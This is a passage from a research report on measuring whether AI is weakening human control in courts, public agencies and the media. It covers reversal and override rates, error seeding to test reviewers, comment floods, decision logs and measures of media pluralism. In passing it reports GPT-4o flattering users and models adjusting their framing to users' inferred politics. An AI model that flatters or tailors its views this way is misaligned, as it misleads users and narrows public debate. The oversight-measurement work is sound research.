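Recent cases can also seem faster than they are. In an example from Shah and Levy, half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen, so the average is a year. Among cases filed in the past twelve months, only six-month cases have finished, so courts seem twice as fast as they are. A court that adopted AI last year would appear to have sped up even if the tool had no effect. Shah and Levy avoid this by comparing only cases that have had the same time to finish.

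The share of appeals that end in a reversal depends on who appeals, even though reversals seem like the most direct evidence of bad reasoning. Suppose losing parties appeal 100 of a court's rulings each year, and the higher court reverses 10. Then AI makes appeals cheaper, and losing parties bring another 100 appeals. Most of these are weak, and only 2 succeed. The reversal rate falls from 10 to 6 percent, although the rulings are no better.

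AI could also lower the reversal rate by making rulings more conventional. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT-4o a case that human judges had decided in earlier experiments and found that the model followed precedent more closely than the judges did. If judges adopted drafts like the model's, higher courts would probably reverse them less often. Many people would consider fewer reversals an improvement, but they could also mean that judges raise fewer of the doubts that lead higher courts to reconsider a bad precedent. The Dutch benefits scandal shows the risk, because until 2019 a lower court that followed precedent would have ruled against the parents.

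A rise in reversals would also be ambiguous, since higher courts may have become more alert to AI errors. Recording why each reversal happened would be more useful. If more reversals came from judges misreading the file or ignoring an argument, that would suggest careless reasoning, whereas disagreements over unsettled law would not.

### What official statistics record

The European Commission's EU Justice Scoreboard compares the courts of EU member states every year on efficiency, quality and independence. Much of its data comes from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body that publishes its own evaluation of courts across Europe every two years.

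The Scoreboard and CEPEJ both cover AI mainly as equipment. A country gets a higher total on one of the Scoreboard's charts on digital tools if its courts and prosecutors use AI in their core activities. CEPEJ keeps a public list of AI tools for courts and lawyers and what they do. The ethical charter it adopted in 2018 calls for users to stay in control of their choices. Neither regularly measures whether judges stay in control, for example by recording how much they change AI drafts.

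Court efficiency figures can improve whether or not judges still reason through cases themselves. One published figure is "disposition time", which is the number of pending cases at the end of the year divided by the number resolved during the year, times 365. A court that resolves 1,000 cases and has 500 left has a disposition time of about 183 days. If AI drafts help it resolve 1,250 and leave only 250, the figure drops to 73 days, even if the judges signed every draft unread.

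To measure independence, the Scoreboard uses surveys of the public and companies about how independent they think their courts are. Those who give a poor rating are asked about reasons such as pressure from politicians or economic interests. As with V-Dem's court questions, the assumption is that someone is interfering. Most respondents also know even less than V-Dem's experts about how judges draft their rulings.

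A court system could measure AI's effect on judges' reasoning by reviewing a random sample of rulings every year, starting before it adopts AI. Experienced judges from elsewhere would read each ruling alongside the case file, without knowing whether AI had helped. They would check whether the ruling gets the facts right, answers the losing side's main argument and cites cases that support it. The court could also ask the judge who signed the ruling to explain it without notes. A sample of 400 rulings a year would be enough to detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent in the share that answer the main argument, but not a fall from 90 to 88 percent. This would cost far more than counting AI tools, and no court system appears to publish anything like it.

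## What early signs can be measured in oversight bodies and public agencies?

Agencies and oversight bodies publish much less about individual decisions than courts, which publish many of their rulings. But they usually count the comments, complaints and records requests they receive, so a rise in these is the easiest sign of AI to find. Measuring how well officials handle these submissions is harder and usually requires the agency's cooperation.

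### Are public channels flooding?

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the widest search so far. It started from 2,288 services in 12 countries and found 84 surges that officials or a credible outside source had blamed on AI. Officials themselves blamed AI for 58 of these. In most cases, people had used a language model to write the text and done everything else by hand.

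Submissions had grown longer or more complex in 90 percent of the cases, but more numerous in only 60 percent. Some filings in German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages. An agency that only counts submissions could therefore miss much of the extra work.

Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the surges. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and in some of those the figures were already rising before ChatGPT came out. The strain has also been moderate so far.

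Figures from individual bodies are mixed. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 percent from 2024. The office thinks this is partly because AI tools recommend it to people who ask for help. Inquiries rose only 19 percent, so there were about 14 per 100 complaints, down from 18. This ratio may have fallen because chatbots are sending the office complaints it can't take up, or because the office is short of staff time. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the ombudsman has asked other EU complaint bodies about AI's effect on them.

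Other surges may have little to do with AI. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the bureau blames credit repair firms and social media influencers. In Britain, the Public Service Ombudsman's *Making a complaint* warns of waits of up to eight months after a 31 percent rise in complaints needing investigation, but gives no cause for the rise.

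The number of requests for official records in Britain can change quickly. In May 2026, the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) described a growing number of complex AI-written requests, some of which misquoted the law. *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026) reported that requests to central government had reached record highs. But *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), published that June, showed 20,592 requests to central government from January to March, 10 percent fewer than a year earlier. The regulator may still be right, because its guidance also covers bodies such as local councils, and fewer requests can take more work if each is more complex.

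AI can also reduce complaints. Research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, found that AI was more likely to discourage unhappy clients from complaining than to encourage them (described in Rose 2026, *LeO*). This saves everyone time when the complaints are weak, but when they are sound, an oversight body loses some of its best evidence about what is going wrong.

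### What comment counts leave out

The official count of public comments on proposed US regulations was unreliable until recently. Regulations.gov asked people who attached a file how many others their comment represented, and added any number up to 999,999 to the total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test that raised one count from 310 to over a million. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grant rules, when the true number was about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

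Even an accurate count of comments doesn't measure how useful they are. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that only a few in a very large batch may help improve a rule.

A better measure is what agencies do with public comments. *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments to the rules they concern. Commenters contributed specialised knowledge about a third of the time, and when agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted commenters' wording 11 to 26 percent of the time. If agencies adopted commenters' wording less often as the number of comments rose, they might be missing useful comments.

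*DOCKET* also tested whether language models make the same arguments as the public. The models mostly made points that government bodies and industry had made, and rarely those made by unions, advocates or individuals, even when told to write as one of them. If more people draft comments with AI, some of the arguments that models rarely make could become less common even as more people take part. Researchers could track this by comparing new comments with those from before 2022.

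### The emails to Southern California's air regulator

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against a plan to put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan. Most of its agenda items attract fewer than half a dozen comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing to officials.

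The headline goes further than the evidence. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI, and Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district never definitively concluded that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so a 4 percent response rate would have produced at least 20,000 genuine messages.

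There is better evidence that some of the emails were not genuine. The district contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the message. That is worrying, but with five replies the true share of supposed senders who knew nothing about the message could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, even if the people who replied were typical.

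It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. GovTech quotes agency insiders who were almost certain the emails had an influence. But a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and the consultant behind the campaign says almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan.

Checking authenticity afterwards is hard. To estimate the share of false emails to within five percentage points, the district would need about 400 replies, which would mean contacting 14,000 people at the same response rate. It would be easier to send each commenter a confirmation link when they submit and count how many never click it. The district is considering human verification for all comments. A California bill, SB 1159, would let agencies ignore AI-generated comments, but agencies would first have to identify them.

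### Testing a channel before it floods

Agencies can test how they would cope with a surge of AI-generated input before one happens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose stress-testing public channels with growing amounts of such input and measuring whether throughput collapses, how many human submissions get displaced, and how far errors multiply. They don't give a detailed procedure, but an agency could run the test on a closed copy of its system, using old appeals whose correct outcomes it knows.

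Suppose an office receives 1,000 real appeals a week and can read 1,000. The test adds synthetic appeals in random order, then runs again with a filter that removes 90 percent of synthetic appeals but wrongly rejects 5 percent of real ones.

| Synthetic appeals added | Real appeals read, no filter | Real appeals read, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 905 |
| 3,000 | 250 | 760 |
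| 9,000 | 100 | 514 |

Throughput looks healthy in almost every row because staff still read about 1,000 appeals a week, so the damage shows up only when the office counts real appeals separately. The filter helps a great deal in a flood, but it turns away 50 real people every week, even when there is no flood. Staff under pressure may also decide more appeals wrongly. To measure these errors, the office would compare its decisions with the known correct outcomes.

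The test should count appeals that real people wrote with AI as real, because most of the surges Schmitz and colleagues found came from ordinary users acting in good faith. The researchers expect the greatest risk in services where people can win money but were once put off by complicated paperwork, such as taxes and court claims, so those would be sensible places to start.

An agency will probably act before its backlog becomes unmanageable. Governments had already made submitting harder in 14 of the 84 cases. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some consultation submissions by IP address, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for records requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most floods of submissions. New barriers may therefore be an earlier sign of trouble than backlogs, especially if the agency records who stops applying after it introduces them.

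### What does a 2 percent override rate mean?

Officials are often supposed to check an AI system's recommendations. An agency can measure these checks by tracking how often officials override the system, how long they spend on each review, and what share of challenged decisions are reversed on appeal.

A low override rate may mean that the system is good or that the reviewers are not paying attention. If two offices each handle 10,000 recommendations and reviewers in both reject 200, the quality of review may still differ between them.

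| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 (2%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers catch | 200 | 200 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that go out | 0 | 800 |
| Expected catches out of 100 seeded errors | 100 | 20 |

The last row shows how to tell the two offices apart. The agency seeds the reviewers' normal work with 100 cases that carry deliberately wrong recommendations, and withdraws them before any decision goes out. Office A's reviewers should catch all 100, and Office B's about 20.

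The result also gives an estimate of how often the system is wrong. If reviewers catch 20 percent of errors and override 2 percent of recommendations, the system errs in about 2 / 0.2 = 10 percent of cases. With only 100 seeded errors, the true catch rate could be between 13 and 29 percent, which puts the system's error rate between about 7 and 15 percent.

This calculation assumes that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation. If they sometimes do, the full formula is:

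Override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reject. A perfect system with careless reviewers could also have an override rate of 2 percent, and every override would be a mistake. The agency can estimate f by also seeding cases where it knows the recommendation is right.

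Seeded errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes. A wrong date of birth is easier to spot than a plausible misreading of a medical report, so a test full of obvious errors would overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. Reviewers may also concentrate harder when they expect a test, which is a reason to seed a few errors continuously instead of running occasional tests. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags.

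Field evidence from public agencies is scarce. One of the best examples comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made a child-welfare tool display some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. This is evidence that people don't simply accept whatever a computer recommends. But the staff also had the original report about the child, and an official who reads only an AI-written summary has much less to check it against.

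Tests of the AI system can help to interpret an override rate too. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, cites a 2024 study in which leading legal research tools produced false material in roughly 17 to 33 percent of answers. If an agency's lawyers had used a tool that erred 17 percent of the time and corrected only 2 percent of its answers, they would have caught at most 12 percent of the errors. (Newer tools may do much better, so an agency would need a current figure for its own tool.)

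Review times can show that officials approved decisions too quickly to have really checked them. The official who refused the woman's disability payment had forty more files to review in an afternoon, or about six minutes for each. A fall in the average time is as ambiguous here as it is in courts. The share of approvals that officials gave faster than anyone could have read the file is a more useful measure.

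As in courts, reversal rates depend on who appeals. Reversals also have little effect if the agency ignores them, as Australia's welfare department did with Robodebt.

### Can anyone still check the system?

Planting errors in an AI system's output tests how well officials review its work, but not whether they could do the work themselves. To test that, an agency could send a random 2 percent of cases to officials who don't see the AI's recommendation. Where the official and the system disagree, a senior colleague would settle the case without knowing which answer was the AI's.

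An office with 10,000 cases would get 200 such comparisons a year. It could use them to check whether its staff's unaided accuracy was falling, which the "dependency index" proposed in the Social Europe essay is meant to show, and to get a second estimate of the system's error rate. Handling the 200 cases without the system would take staff time, but it would also keep them in practice.

A yearly comparison may be too slow for AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed civil servants and concluded that agents need continuous oversight, with closer cooperation between departments and between the people who set the rules and those who run the systems.

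**Decision logs.** Outside auditors also need records. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want public bodies to log the inputs to each AI-assisted decision, the model and prompt versions, the sources the system retrieved and the system's uncertainty, in a form that auditors can search across cases. The agency that refused the disability claim had kept only its letter. With a searchable log, an auditor could have looked for everyone with the same condition who got the same refusal.

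Niu would also log the documents that a system leaves out when it prepares a case file, with a short reason for each, such as "duplicate" or "too old". Such a system often finds more documents than it can use, so it ranks them and drops some. With the log, an auditor could check whether the system regularly drops, say, letters from claimants' doctors, a pattern that can't be detected from the cited documents alone.

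To test whether anyone can still retrace an agency's decisions, an auditor can pick 100 at random and measure what share can be reconstructed from the log. This doesn't test whether officials thought about their decisions, since a log can show only that an official took steps such as opening a file and clicking "approve".

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. A register helps outsiders only if it is reasonably complete, and agencies can publish entries long after the rules require them. Britain said in February 2024 that central departments would have to register their algorithms, but that November the Guardian reported that no department had registered one since the announcement. Departments have added entries since the report.

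A long register of AI systems may still be incomplete. One way to check is to compare it with a separate list, such as one compiled from government contracts. If the register has 60 systems, the contract list has 50, and 20 are on both, the register contains 40 percent of the systems found through contracts. If it contains the same share of all systems, there are about 150 in total. The true number is probably higher, because staff may use a general chatbot that appears on neither list.

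### Stronger uses, stricter safeguards

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose "Institutional Safety Levels", under which a public body decides in advance what safeguards it must have before it uses AI for more consequential work. They give these examples:

| Use of AI | Required safeguards |
|---|---|
| Drafting internal research memos in a court | The starting point, with no special safeguards listed |
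| Recommending sentences or bail | Telling the people affected, keeping full reasoning traces, human sign-off and a way to appeal |
| Drafting text with legal force, or enabling filing by a whole population | An outside audit or permission before use |

Auditors could compare a court's actual use of AI with the level it has declared. If that use had gradually risen to a higher level without the matching safeguards, that would be an early warning.

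The proposal is still a sketch, and its lowest level may be too lenient. The intern whose ChatGPT research ended up in Judge Neals's withdrawn order was doing roughly the work the first row covers. The second row relies on human sign-off, which may offer very little protection if reviewers miss four errors in five. The proposal would be stronger if a court could move up a level only after its reviewers had caught, for example, 90 percent of deliberately planted errors.

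Niu suggests a related test for agencies with a separate safety team that can block new systems. The team should be able to show cases in which it delayed or stopped a release. If it has none, it may have reviewed only good systems, but auditors would have reason to look more closely.

### Do capable states fail less, or just less visibly?

A researcher could count AI failures that become public instead of looking inside agencies. The AI Incident Database collects such failures mainly from news reports, so a low count may mean either that a country has few failures or that few reach the press. If two countries each have 100 failures, and journalists report 10 in one and 2 in the other, the second looks five times safer.

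Niu looked for this problem in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. The study compares each country's incidents with its score on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which measures how far a government has put its services online, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a country's score was 0.1 higher, the chance that the database contained any incident from that country the following year was about 10 percentage points lower.

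Niu's explanation is that well-organised digital administrations absorb complaints and errors internally, so fewer become public. If so, incident counts would be a seriously flawed early sign, because they could fall as an institution became less open to challenge.

The evidence is thin. The main estimate uses 80 yearly observations from ten countries, and the UN updates the index only every two years. With a standard adjustment for so few countries, the 95 percent interval for a 0.1 higher score runs from a drop of about 21 percentage points to a rise of 1. A second model gives a clearer result but can use only six of the countries. Both models allow for a steady trend over time, but this wouldn't fully account for a sudden jump in reporting after ChatGPT's release. The link is specifically with online services, so it may not hold for state capacity in general.

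The obvious alternative is that capable states make fewer mistakes. Niu accepts that the data can't rule this out but gives two reasons to doubt it. One is that countries with better online services didn't have a lower rate of incidents per person once incidents had become visible. That estimate is too imprecise to count against the alternative. The comparison is also supposed to leave out years without incidents, but the published results list all 80 observations for it, so it is unclear whether it does.

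The other reason is that Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal did harm for years in highly digitised countries. But Niu picked them because they were failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often a quiet record is misleading.

Better evidence would have to come from failures that researchers find for themselves, by auditing random samples of decisions in several countries in the same way. The two explanations predict different results:

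| What researchers would measure | If capable states fail less | If their failures are less visible |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the audited decisions | Lower in more capable states | About the same |
| Share of known faults that had already become public | About the same | Lower in more capable states |
| Time between an agency's first record of a fault and the first public report | About the same | Longer in more capable states |

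Both explanations could be partly right, in which case capable states would make fewer errors and disclose a smaller share of them. Auditing about 1,100 decisions per country would give an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an error rate of 2 percent from one of 4 percent.

Until someone does this, a change in the number of public failures is hard to interpret, partly because governments control much of what the public can see. *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US consumer finance bureau said it would stop publishing the text of complaints because they give only one side of the story. Outsiders will then find fewer problems in new complaints, whether or not banks treat customers better, and researchers will no longer be able to check those complaints for signs of AI writing.

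## What early signs can be measured in public debate and the media?

Unlike courts and agencies, public debate doesn't produce decisions that outsiders can sample and check, so researchers mostly count voices, such as newspapers, speakers and public comments. These counts can mislead if many of the people behind those voices consult the same few AI models, because a country could then have hundreds of outlets but far fewer independent views.

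### How many of the voices are independent?

The earlier example of 101 voters covered only the cases where everyone judges independently or everyone repeats one source. Real cases usually fall in between. In the table, voters who judge for themselves are again right 60 percent of the time, and so is the adviser the others follow.

| Voters who follow the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
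|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 30 | 61% |
| 101 | 60% |

Twenty followers are enough to cause most of the damage because they all vote the same way. When the adviser is wrong, at least 51 of the other 81 voters have to be right for the majority to reach the correct answer, which happens only about a third of the time.

A second formula covers estimates instead of votes. If n voices have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two voices correlate at r, then their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent voices:

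n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation (r) of 0.1, 100 voices are worth 100 / 10.9, or about nine, independent ones. Adding more voices hardly helps, since the result can never exceed 1/r, which is ten here. (For the same reason, a larger panel of V-Dem experts would not remove an error they share.) If AI raised the correlation to 0.2, the 100 voices would be worth about five independent ones.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that voters and journalists were never fully independent, because they have always shared evidence and news sources, so the question is whether AI makes their errors more correlated. Sharing an AI adviser can also help. If it were right 99 percent of the time, everyone would do better to follow it than to follow the majority view of people judging independently, although nobody would then catch its remaining mistakes.

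For factual reporting, researchers could directly estimate the correlation between different outlets' errors. Suppose two newspapers each misreport 2 percent of court rulings. If their errors were independent, both would misreport the same ruling about four times in 10,000. If both did so 24 times in 10,000, the correlation would be about 0.1. Researchers would have to check many rulings, and the method wouldn't work for disputes about values, where there is no agreed right answer. For those, they would have to look at the range of arguments people make.

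### Do different models give the same answers?

Using several models would not add much independence if they all gave similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. The researchers put each request 50 times to each of more than 70 models, with settings that allow a lot of variation. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests mostly score between 0.1 and 0.2.

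Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Some shared wording. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores are hard to interpret. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8, a level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of repetition. Pairs in their study passed that level two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain the whole effect. But neither team collected answers from people, who might also repeat each other.

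The models do seem to repeat certain ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. However, answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, and changing the instructions reliably made answers more diverse. The variety of answers may therefore depend as much on how people use a model as on which model they use.

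Metaphors are also very different from arguments about taxes. The *DOCKET* finding that models mostly repeat the points of government bodies and industry is more relevant to public debate.

### What happens when people write with AI?

Similar answers from models do not necessarily lead to similar writing, because people can reject or rewrite a model's suggestions. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories more highly on average, but those stories resembled each other more than the stories written without AI did.

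Padmakumar and He studied argumentative essays, which are closer to public debate. Essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, were less diverse than essays they wrote alone, but essays written with the original GPT-3, which lacked that training, were not. This suggests that the loss of diversity comes partly from how developers train models, and that developers could reduce it.

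An experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues had a different result. More than 800 people saw ideas from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both, and then added their own. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse collection, though the individual ideas were no more creative. The AI's ideas were added to other people's, whereas a journalist on a deadline may use a model instead of calling anyone.

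AI-written text is already common in the press. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports an audit in which the Pangram detector flagged 9.1 percent of recent articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. False alarms could explain very few of these flags, because Pangram wrongly flags only about 0.08 percent of human-written texts. Smaller local papers used AI more. Of the 200 flagged articles the researchers read, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

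Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had written or modified nearly 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024. Evidence of AI use in legislative speeches is mostly anecdotal. In September 2025 the British MP Tom Tugendhat mocked colleagues for opening with "I rise to speak", which he took as a sign that they had used ChatGPT.

As in courts, these shares measure only how much AI is used. A detector may give the same percentage whether ten local papers use AI to tidy up their own original reports or to rewrite the same press release.

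### Could assistants drive people apart instead?

An AI assistant may adapt to each user and confirm what they already believe. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research by Karadal and Kekulluoglu, who found that once a model has inferred a user's politics, it keeps adjusting its vocabulary and framing, even on unrelated topics.

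In an experiment with 900 people, Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 personal details about the people it was debating. The odds that people moved towards its position were over 80 percent higher than with a human opponent who had no such details. The experiment is better evidence that personalised arguments change minds than that they harden existing views. In another study, by Costello and colleagues, conversations with a model made people less confident in conspiracy theories they believed.

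Both effects could occur together. A model might nudge undecided users towards its default view while agreeing with users who already hold strong opinions. A single measure of how varied opinions are could then miss the change.

Suppose a country has two equally large political camps, and a survey scores everyone's opinion from 0 to 100. At first the camps average 40 and 60, with a standard deviation of 20 within each, so the overall variance is 20² + 10² = 500. Ten years later the camps average 30 and 70, with a standard deviation of 10 within each. The overall variance is still 500 (10² + 20²), although the camps are twice as far apart and the standard deviation within each has halved.

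Researchers would therefore need several measures:

| Measure | If assistants make people more alike | If assistants harden differences |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the camps' average opinions | Shrinks | Grows |
| Variety of arguments within each camp | Shrinks | May also shrink |
| A model's answers to users with different known politics | Similar | Tailored to each side |
| Opinions of the same people, surveyed again after months of use | Move towards the model's default | Move further in the direction they already leaned |

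The third measure is the easiest to collect, because researchers can create test accounts with different political histories and ask the same questions from each. But it covers only the model's answers, which people may ignore. The fourth is closer to the outcome, but it requires a comparison with people who rarely use AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call for such tests on whole populations or simulated publics, and note that research on these large-scale effects is still lacking.

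### What the Media Pluralism Monitor measures

Europe already has a yearly assessment of media pluralism, the *Media Pluralism Monitor* from the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom. It covers 31 countries, with about 200 questions grouped into 20 indicators across four areas: fundamental protection, market plurality, political independence and social inclusiveness.

In the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *MPM 2026 Questionnaire* (2026), researchers in each country answer most questions by choosing an option that stands for low, medium or high risk. For the others, they enter a number. The questionnaire treats a newspaper market as low-risk if the four largest owners have under 40 percent of revenue, and high-risk if they have over 60 percent. The Centre combines the answers into percentage scores, with higher scores meaning more risk.

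In 2025 the Centre added two questions, on whether AI companies pay publishers for using their copyrighted content and whether the terms are public. A country is rated low-risk if it has many substantial deals, and medium-risk if the deals are few or limited to the main outlets. Under the guidance for another question, about innovation in newsrooms, researchers should not give a low-risk answer for AI that replaces journalists.

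Payment can support pluralism by keeping reporters employed. But a country could score well on these questions while its news became more uniform. If twelve newspaper owners had equal market shares, the top four would hold 33 percent, which counts as low risk, even if all their newspapers drafted articles with the same AI model. V-Dem's question about media perspectives has a similar gap.

The 2026 edition came out on 29 June. Lusa's *Portugal* (2026), a news agency report, gives an average risk score of 49 percent for the European Union, with Sweden lowest at 26 percent. According to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, the two worst indicators were concentration among media companies and in digital markets, both at "very high risk". In 2025, only four countries had rules that allowed a separate assessment of how a media merger would affect pluralism.

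These results describe a problem older than generative AI, and the Monitor is not well suited to showing whether AI is making it worse. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *MPM 2025 results* reports that 40 of the 200 questions were new or changed that year, so the scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. Researchers can still track individual questions that stayed the same, such as whether the number of employed journalists rose or fell.

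### Who supplies the models, and which sources do they use?

Regulators could extend the Monitor's approach by measuring concentration among AI suppliers. A common method is to square each supplier's market share and add the results. If 60 percent of newsrooms rely mainly on one model, 30 percent on a second and 10 percent on a third, the sum is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Dividing 1 by this sum gives about 2.2, so the market is about as concentrated as one with two equal suppliers.

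The calculation has to use the underlying models rather than the brands, because several newsroom products may run on the same model. Newsrooms would have to disclose which models they use, and the newspaper audit suggests that few disclose even that they use AI. If different suppliers' models make similar mistakes, the result would overstate independence. But a concentrated market does less harm if journalists use the model only to check spelling.

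AI also comes between news outlets and their readers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of AI tools for news doubled in a year, from 3 to 6 percent of people across six countries. AI summaries above search results reach many more people.

One measure of how AI search summaries affect publishers is how often people still visit their sites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The summaries probably don't explain the whole difference, because Google may show them mainly for questions that need little further reading. Still, a fall in referrals could be an early sign that pluralism is weakening, since an outlet that loses readers and income may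 later lay off reporters.

The other measure is which outlets AI systems cite. For its *AI Pluralism Monitor* (2026), the Media and Journalism Research Center puts questions about news and politics to nine major AI systems in ten countries, in English and the main local language. It records which sources appear and how clearly the systems credit them. It also looks for overreliance on dominant or state-aligned outlets. This matters in a country such as Hungary, which has its own edition of the project, the Center's *AI Information Map* (2026).

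Citation counts need a comparison to be useful. If four outlets receive 70 percent of an AI system's citations but 80 percent of the links in ordinary search results for the same questions, the AI system favours those outlets less than search does. Researchers should repeat the comparison every month, because companies change their systems often. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Study Launched* summarises a study in which Dragomir proposes combining measures like these with older data on ownership and audiences. The study sets out what data seven countries would need but has no results yet.

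### What would count as a warning?

The most direct warning sign would be a narrower range of arguments on contested issues than in the years before AI use became widespread. Researchers could choose an issue such as rent control, collect opinion articles and speeches from each year, and list the arguments in each text. They should use equal-sized samples every year, because larger samples contain more different arguments.

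Counting the different arguments would not be enough, since a rare argument would count as much as a dominant one. Schaeffer and colleagues used a better measure for metaphors, the "effective number", which also takes account of how common each one is. If p is the share of each argument, the formula is:

Effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Ten equally common arguments have an effective number of 10. If one argument makes up 91 percent and the other nine make up 1 percent each, the effective number is only about 1.6, although all ten still appear.

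To limit false alarms, researchers could choose 20 issues in advance and calculate the effective number for each issue in each year from 2012 to 2021. They could then treat it as a warning sign if an issue's number in a new year is lower than in all ten of those years. If nothing has changed, each issue has about a one in eleven chance of showing this sign, so researchers should expect about two of the 20 to show it. The chance of six or more would be less than 1 percent if the issues were independent. But a war or an election can narrow debate on many issues at once, so one bad year would be weaker evidence than several.

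Finding a good baseline is the hardest part. Newsrooms were shrinking and sharing more agency copy well before ChatGPT, so the comparison has to allow for that trend. Arguments can also disappear for healthy reasons, such as when debate about a new vaccine narrows because the evidence has settled an early dispute. Archives are uneven too, because outlets that close often take their websites down.

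Parliamentary transcripts are probably the best place to start. They go back decades, identify every speaker and include debates that recur each year, such as those on the budget. But they cover only politicians, whose parties may tell them what to argue. Newspaper archives and public comments would add other voices, but researchers would have to keep the mix of sources constant. If a few prolific new websites joined the sample in 2026, the measured diversity could rise even as the older papers became more alike.

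## What new measures have researchers proposed for human control and national exposure?

An audit of court rulings or a count of newspaper arguments can warn of trouble in one place, but the two can't be combined to measure how much control people still have over their institutions. Some researchers have therefore proposed measures of human control that would apply to any decision-making body, from a licensing board to a parliament. Others have tried to score countries on how exposed they are to political damage from AI.

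### A list from January 2025

Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could gradually lose influence over the state, suggested that researchers track how complex legislation is, what role AI plays in legal processes, policymaking and the security services, and whether democratic mechanisms such as elections still influence outcomes. They didn't say how to calculate any of these, and progress since then has been uneven.

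Researchers have done the most work on legal processes. Jaitley and colleagues surveyed federal judges about their use of AI, and others have used AI detectors to estimate how many complaints AI helped to write. Some oversight bodies also disclose their own use. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, publishes a table of its AI tools, including one that lets auditors search and sort the findings of other audits. Its policy requires a person to review AI-generated content before it informs an audit. But these surveys, estimates and disclosures only measure adoption. The table, for example, doesn't show how often GAO's reviewers change what the AI has written.

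A randomised trial has shown how to measure AI's influence on policymaking more directly. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code. For each of four choices about method, and then for the recommendation itself, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this, and the agent made an honest case for its side.

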